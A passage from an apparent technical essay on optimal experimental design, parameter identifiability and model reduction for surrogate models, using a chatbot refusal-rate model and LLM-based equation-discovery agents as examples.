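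The gain would be smaller if the answers were more predictable. If the chatbot refused 90% of the new requests, each would add only 0.09, and the standard deviation would be 0.30. For this reason, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which develops adaptive tests for LLMs, skips questions that a model would almost certainly get right or wrong.

### Optimal design

Optimal experimental design chooses inputs by their effect on the Fisher information matrix. A D-optimal design maximises the matrix's determinant, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of well-fitting parameter settings. An E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which shortens the ellipsoid's longest axis. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the parameter estimates. The table applies the D- and E-optimality criteria to the refusal surrogate, again assuming even odds.

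| Prompts added to the log | Determinant (log alone = 1) | Smallest eigenvalue | Standard deviation of b1 | Standard deviation of log-odds at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 like those in the log | 8 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 100 dangerous and polite | 11 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50 dangerous and polite, 50 harmless and hostile | 12 | 55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The mixed set of prompts scores slightly better on both criteria, but the operator's own prediction is more precise if all 100 prompts are dangerous and polite. The best design therefore depends on what the operator wants to know.

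Researchers can also choose one input at a time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tests an LLM agent with a D-optimal rule that, in the notation used here, picks the question with the largest value of

p(1 − p) xᵀF⁻¹x,

where x lists the question's features, preceded by a 1 if the model has an intercept. The factor xᵀF⁻¹x is the variance of the predicted log-odds. For the refusal log, a dangerous and polite prompt scores 0.101 and a dangerous and hostile one scores 0.002. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) borrows another criterion, V-optimality, which aims to reduce the average variance of a set of predictions.

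Prompts chosen this way are informative but not typical. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* warns that the pass rate on the selected questions may not match the rate on the full benchmark, so it estimates the full-benchmark rate from the fitted model. The operator likewise shouldn't report the refusal rate on 100 specially written prompts as the chatbot's usual rate.

Sometimes researchers cannot observe the behaviour they want to predict, such as the outcome of a simulation too large to run with real LLM agents. Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024), in *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, start from the precision that the prediction needs. They convert it into a matrix J of required information, and look for the smallest weighted set of inputs whose combined information matrix F satisfies

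F ⪰ J,

which means that F provides at least as much information as J about every combination of parameters. Combinations that do not affect the prediction need no information at all, so they can remain sloppy. Because the information can depend on the parameter values, the method collects the chosen data, refits the model and repeats the selection until it stabilises. For a 15-parameter model of the forces between atoms, seven of 2,000 candidate configurations were enough to reach the target precision for one material property.

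When a surrogate models a process that unfolds over time, the researcher chooses which runs to start. Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, found that different parts of a single run can carry very different amounts of information about the equations behind it, and that combining runs with different starting points constrained more directions in parameter space. Their systems were physical, but the same applies to a community of agents that reaches consensus early and then hardly changes.

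### Inputs on which rival models disagree

If the surrogates have different formulas, they have no common parameters to estimate, so researchers look for inputs on which their predictions differ. The usual criterion is T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975. As *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) describes it, the researcher fixes one model and chooses the inputs on which the rival deviates from it most, even when the rival's parameters are set to match it as closely as possible on those inputs.

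If the danger and hostility surrogates each have a slope of 0.5, they predict refusal rates of 62% and 38%, respectively, for a dangerous but polite request. With the log alone, the operator would select the correct surrogate 78% of the time. Adding 1,000 ordinary prompts would raise this to 87%, while adding 100 dangerous but polite ones instead would raise it to about 99%.

*Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) notes that the best design depends on the parameter values of the fixed model, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. A practical search therefore alternates between fitting and querying:

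1. Fit several rival surrogates to the record and keep those close to the best fit.
2. For each input in a large pool, calculate how much their predictions differ, relative to the randomness in the target's outputs.
3. Query the target system on the inputs with the largest differences.
4. Refit all the rivals to the enlarged record and discard those that no longer fit well.
5. Repeat until one rival remains, or until the remaining ones agree on every input available.

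*LLM-ACES* (June 2026) uses such a search to discover differential equations. An LLM guides the choice of candidate equations, and the method runs its next experiment where their predictions differ most. In two physical examples, it recovered interaction terms that other methods missed. One of those methods also collected new data as it ran but still returned oversimplified equations, so active data collection alone was not enough.

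The inputs that best identify the formula may be poor for estimating its parameters. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) shows that when one linear model is a special case of another, T-optimal designs usually contain too few distinct inputs to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. Searching for inputs on which the candidate models disagree also cannot reveal a mistake they all share. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) mentions versions of T-optimality for cases where none of the candidates is true. A simpler precaution is to add some randomly chosen queries.

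### Fixing parameters and adding priors

If a redundancy is exact for every possible input, as with El and colleagues' three couplings, researchers can combine or fix the redundant parameters without changing any prediction.

Fixing a parameter that does affect predictions can make the answer unique and precise but wrong. Suppose the operator sets b2 to zero in the refusal surrogate, although the true values of b1 and b2 are both 0.2. The standard deviation of b1 falls from 0.32 to 0.06, but its estimate settles near 0.40 because it now includes hostility's effect as well as danger's. For a dangerous and polite request, the surrogate predicts a 60% chance of refusal, with a 95% range of 55% to 64%, but the true chance is 50%.

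A prior is a less strict version of the same step. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each slope adds information of 1/0.3² ≈ 11 in every direction. In the sloppy direction, the 1,000 prompts add only 5, so the prior contributes more than twice as much as the data to the split between danger and hostility. This is reasonable only if the prior comes from relevant evidence, such as fits to earlier versions of the chatbot.

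### Removing sloppy parameters

Model reduction derives a simpler formula from a complicated one. Transtrum and colleagues' manifold boundary approximation method starts at the best fit and follows the sloppiest direction, adjusting course as the sensitivities change, until it reaches an edge of the model's surface of possible predictions. There, one or more parameters approach a limit such as zero or infinity. The researcher writes down the formula at that limit, refits it and repeats the process. White and colleagues report that this method produced the 18-parameter version of the growth-factor model.

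In a short task, raising the Q-learning surrogate's sensitivity β while lowering its learning rate α hardly changes the predictions. The model can be reduced by letting α approach zero and β approach infinity while their product stays fixed at κ. The log-odds of repeating the choice after n rewards are then κn, so one parameter replaces two. For κ = 0.5, the reduced model gives log-odds of 0.5 after one reward and 1.0 after two, close to the slow learner's 0.50 and 0.95. After ten rewards, however, it gives 5.0, compared with 3.26 for the slow learner. The reduction is therefore safe only for conditions like those in which the removed parameter had no visible effect.

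*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* argues that following the sloppiest direction misses many simplifications. A formula may be very sensitive to a coefficient that can still be removed because its best estimate is close to zero, while a parameter with a weak effect may be needed. The paper's method, Fisher-geometric pruning, therefore tests specific simplifications. It can set a parameter to zero, send it to infinity, make two parameters equal or opposite, or set an exactly redundant parameter to 1. Except for redundant parameters, a simplification becomes a candidate if the estimate lies within about four standard errors of the simplified form. The method then refits the formula and accepts the change only if the error on held-out data rises by no more than 10%.

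The method recovered the original formula in 47% of runs across 14 artificial settings where recovery was possible in principle, compared with 15% for a version that could only set parameters to zero. On formulas produced by an automated search, pruning usually reduced length and error, but with only 50 observations it improved barely half of the formulas it changed. The method makes one change at a time without backtracking, so an early choice can rule out a better result.

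Held-out data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity in the refusal log. If the estimates of b1 and b2 are both 0.2, a model-reduction method could drop b1, drop b2 or set the two equal. All three reduced surrogates fit the log almost equally well, and the log determines their parameters precisely. But for a dangerous and polite request, they predict refusal rates of 40%, 60% and 50% respectively.

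### Can better-determined parameters make predictions worse?

The main objection to optimal design comes from White and colleagues' growth-factor experiment, in which the model's predictions got worse after data from five experiments had tightly constrained its parameters. Apgar and colleagues had selected those experiments from about 164,000 candidates to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, the E-optimal criterion.

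An approximate model works when the details it omits hardly affect the data. Determining a sloppy parameter requires conditions that make small effects visible, and those conditions can also expose the omitted effects. Under the five experiments, the more detailed model had about 60 eigenvalues large enough to matter, too many for a model with 48 parameters to reproduce. Testing each reaction separately would not have revealed the problem, because White and colleagues had chosen parameter values for which the simplified formula should have been accurate to within 10% for every individual reaction.

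The same thing can happen to a refusal surrogate. In the earlier chatbot example, danger affects refusal only when the wording is hostile, and the surrogate has no interaction term. The operator now adds 1,000 dangerous, polite prompts to the existing 1,000 of each other kind and refits the surrogate.

| Kind of prompt | Chatbot's refusal rate | Surrogate before | Surrogate after |
|---|---|---|---|
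| Harmless and polite | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Harmless and hostile | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Dangerous and hostile | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Dangerous and polite | 10% | 31% | 14% |

Both slopes now have narrower intervals, but the surrogate predicts refusals less accurately on every familiar kind of prompt. With the new data, its three parameters have to fit four refusal rates, and no setting matches all four.

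One reply is that the poor fit is useful because it shows the formula is wrong. If the operator adds the interaction term, the surrogate can match all four rates. White and colleagues agree that such errors can suggest missing mechanisms, but finding the right one may be much harder in a complicated system. In their radiation experiments, they did not know what to add.

White and colleagues also suggest designing experiments for predictions instead of parameters, as Kurniawan and colleagues later did. This avoids exposing details that don't matter to the prediction. But the guarantee in Kurniawan and colleagues' theorem covers only the variance due to uncertain parameters, not errors from a wrong formula. White and colleagues' third suggestion is to search only among experiments for which the model is accurate. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that researchers often can't identify those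 experiments in advance.

The objection is therefore strongest against a researcher who insists on determining every parameter of a fixed formula. It is weaker for AI systems because the operator can query the chatbot again to check a revised surrogate. An operator who only needs the surrogate to work on familiar prompts may reasonably keep the earlier fit and not use it for polite requests.

### Testing identifiability before searching further

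An automated researcher may stop making progress because it has not found the right model or because its data cannot identify one. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built an agent that tests for the second problem before it searches further. Language models propose hypotheses and experiments, and an ordinary program runs the rank test. If the program finds a redundant direction, it checks whether any experiment of the permitted kind could reveal it. It then returns one of three verdicts:

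- The data are sufficient, so the agent should keep searching.
- A better experiment of the same kind would help.
- No experiment of this kind can help, so the agent should change the kind of experiment or report only the identifiable combinations.

Of the 62 systems of differential equations they tested from the ODEBench collection, 60 were identifiable from the data that *LLM-ACES* starts with. One exception was an electrical circuit whose three constants affect its behaviour only through two combinations, so no starting voltage can separate them. The other, a model of harvesting, became identifiable with one additional starting value. The test also handled a standard drug model correctly. Blood samples after an oral dose, however frequent, reveal only the ratio of two of the model's parameters, but an intravenous dose separates the two.

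Shetty and Braga-Neto also compared rules for choosing the next experiment. A-optimal design gave the lowest median error in the parameters (0.0016), followed by D-optimal design (0.0020), disagreement between predictions (0.0028) and random choice (0.0088). A-optimal design had an advantage because it minimises the kind of error they measured. They also used disagreement to estimate the parameters of a known formula, not to choose between formulas.

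They then examined DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which language models try to work out the laws of invented worlds. In two worlds, the marking scheme rewards a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 results with accurate predictions in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with five of nine in the identifiable worlds (p = 0.012). This fits their account, but 11 of the 15 came from a world whose marking scheme also contradicts its simulated physics, which could explain some of the failures.

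The evidence that the test improves an agent's discoveries is weaker. In another invented world, agents found a hidden property in eight of eight runs when they could compare several systems, and in one of eight when they saw only one system. But the instructions for the first group mentioned that such a property existed. In the live test of the complete loop, a language model picked the useful one of two fixed options in three of five choices.

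The test would correctly show that no network can separate El and colleagues' three couplings. It would be less useful for the refusal log because, like any rank test, it ignores noise. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the log's sensitivity matrix is only about ten, far below the test's limit of 10⁸, so the test would classify the data as sufficient. Researchers therefore still need profiles and recovery tests.

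### What a study should report

Anyone who interprets a surrogate's parameters should report which other parameter values give the same or nearly the same predictions. For the refusal log, with both slopes estimated at 0.2, the operator could report that b1 + b2 is 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.52, and that b1 − b2 could be anywhere between about −1.2 and 1.2. An operator who fixed a parameter, chose a prior or used a penalty to get a single answer should say so and show how the answer changes under a reasonable alternative.

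It should also show how much the near-best models, including those with other formulas, disagree on the inputs that matter to the reader. An average over the log would hide this disagreement here, because the three reduced surrogates differ mainly on prompts that are rare in the log.

Finally, the study should describe the range of inputs tested, including their combinations. For the refusal log, the operator should report the separate ranges for danger and hostility, and also that the two ratings differed by more than 0.4 on only about 5% of prompts.
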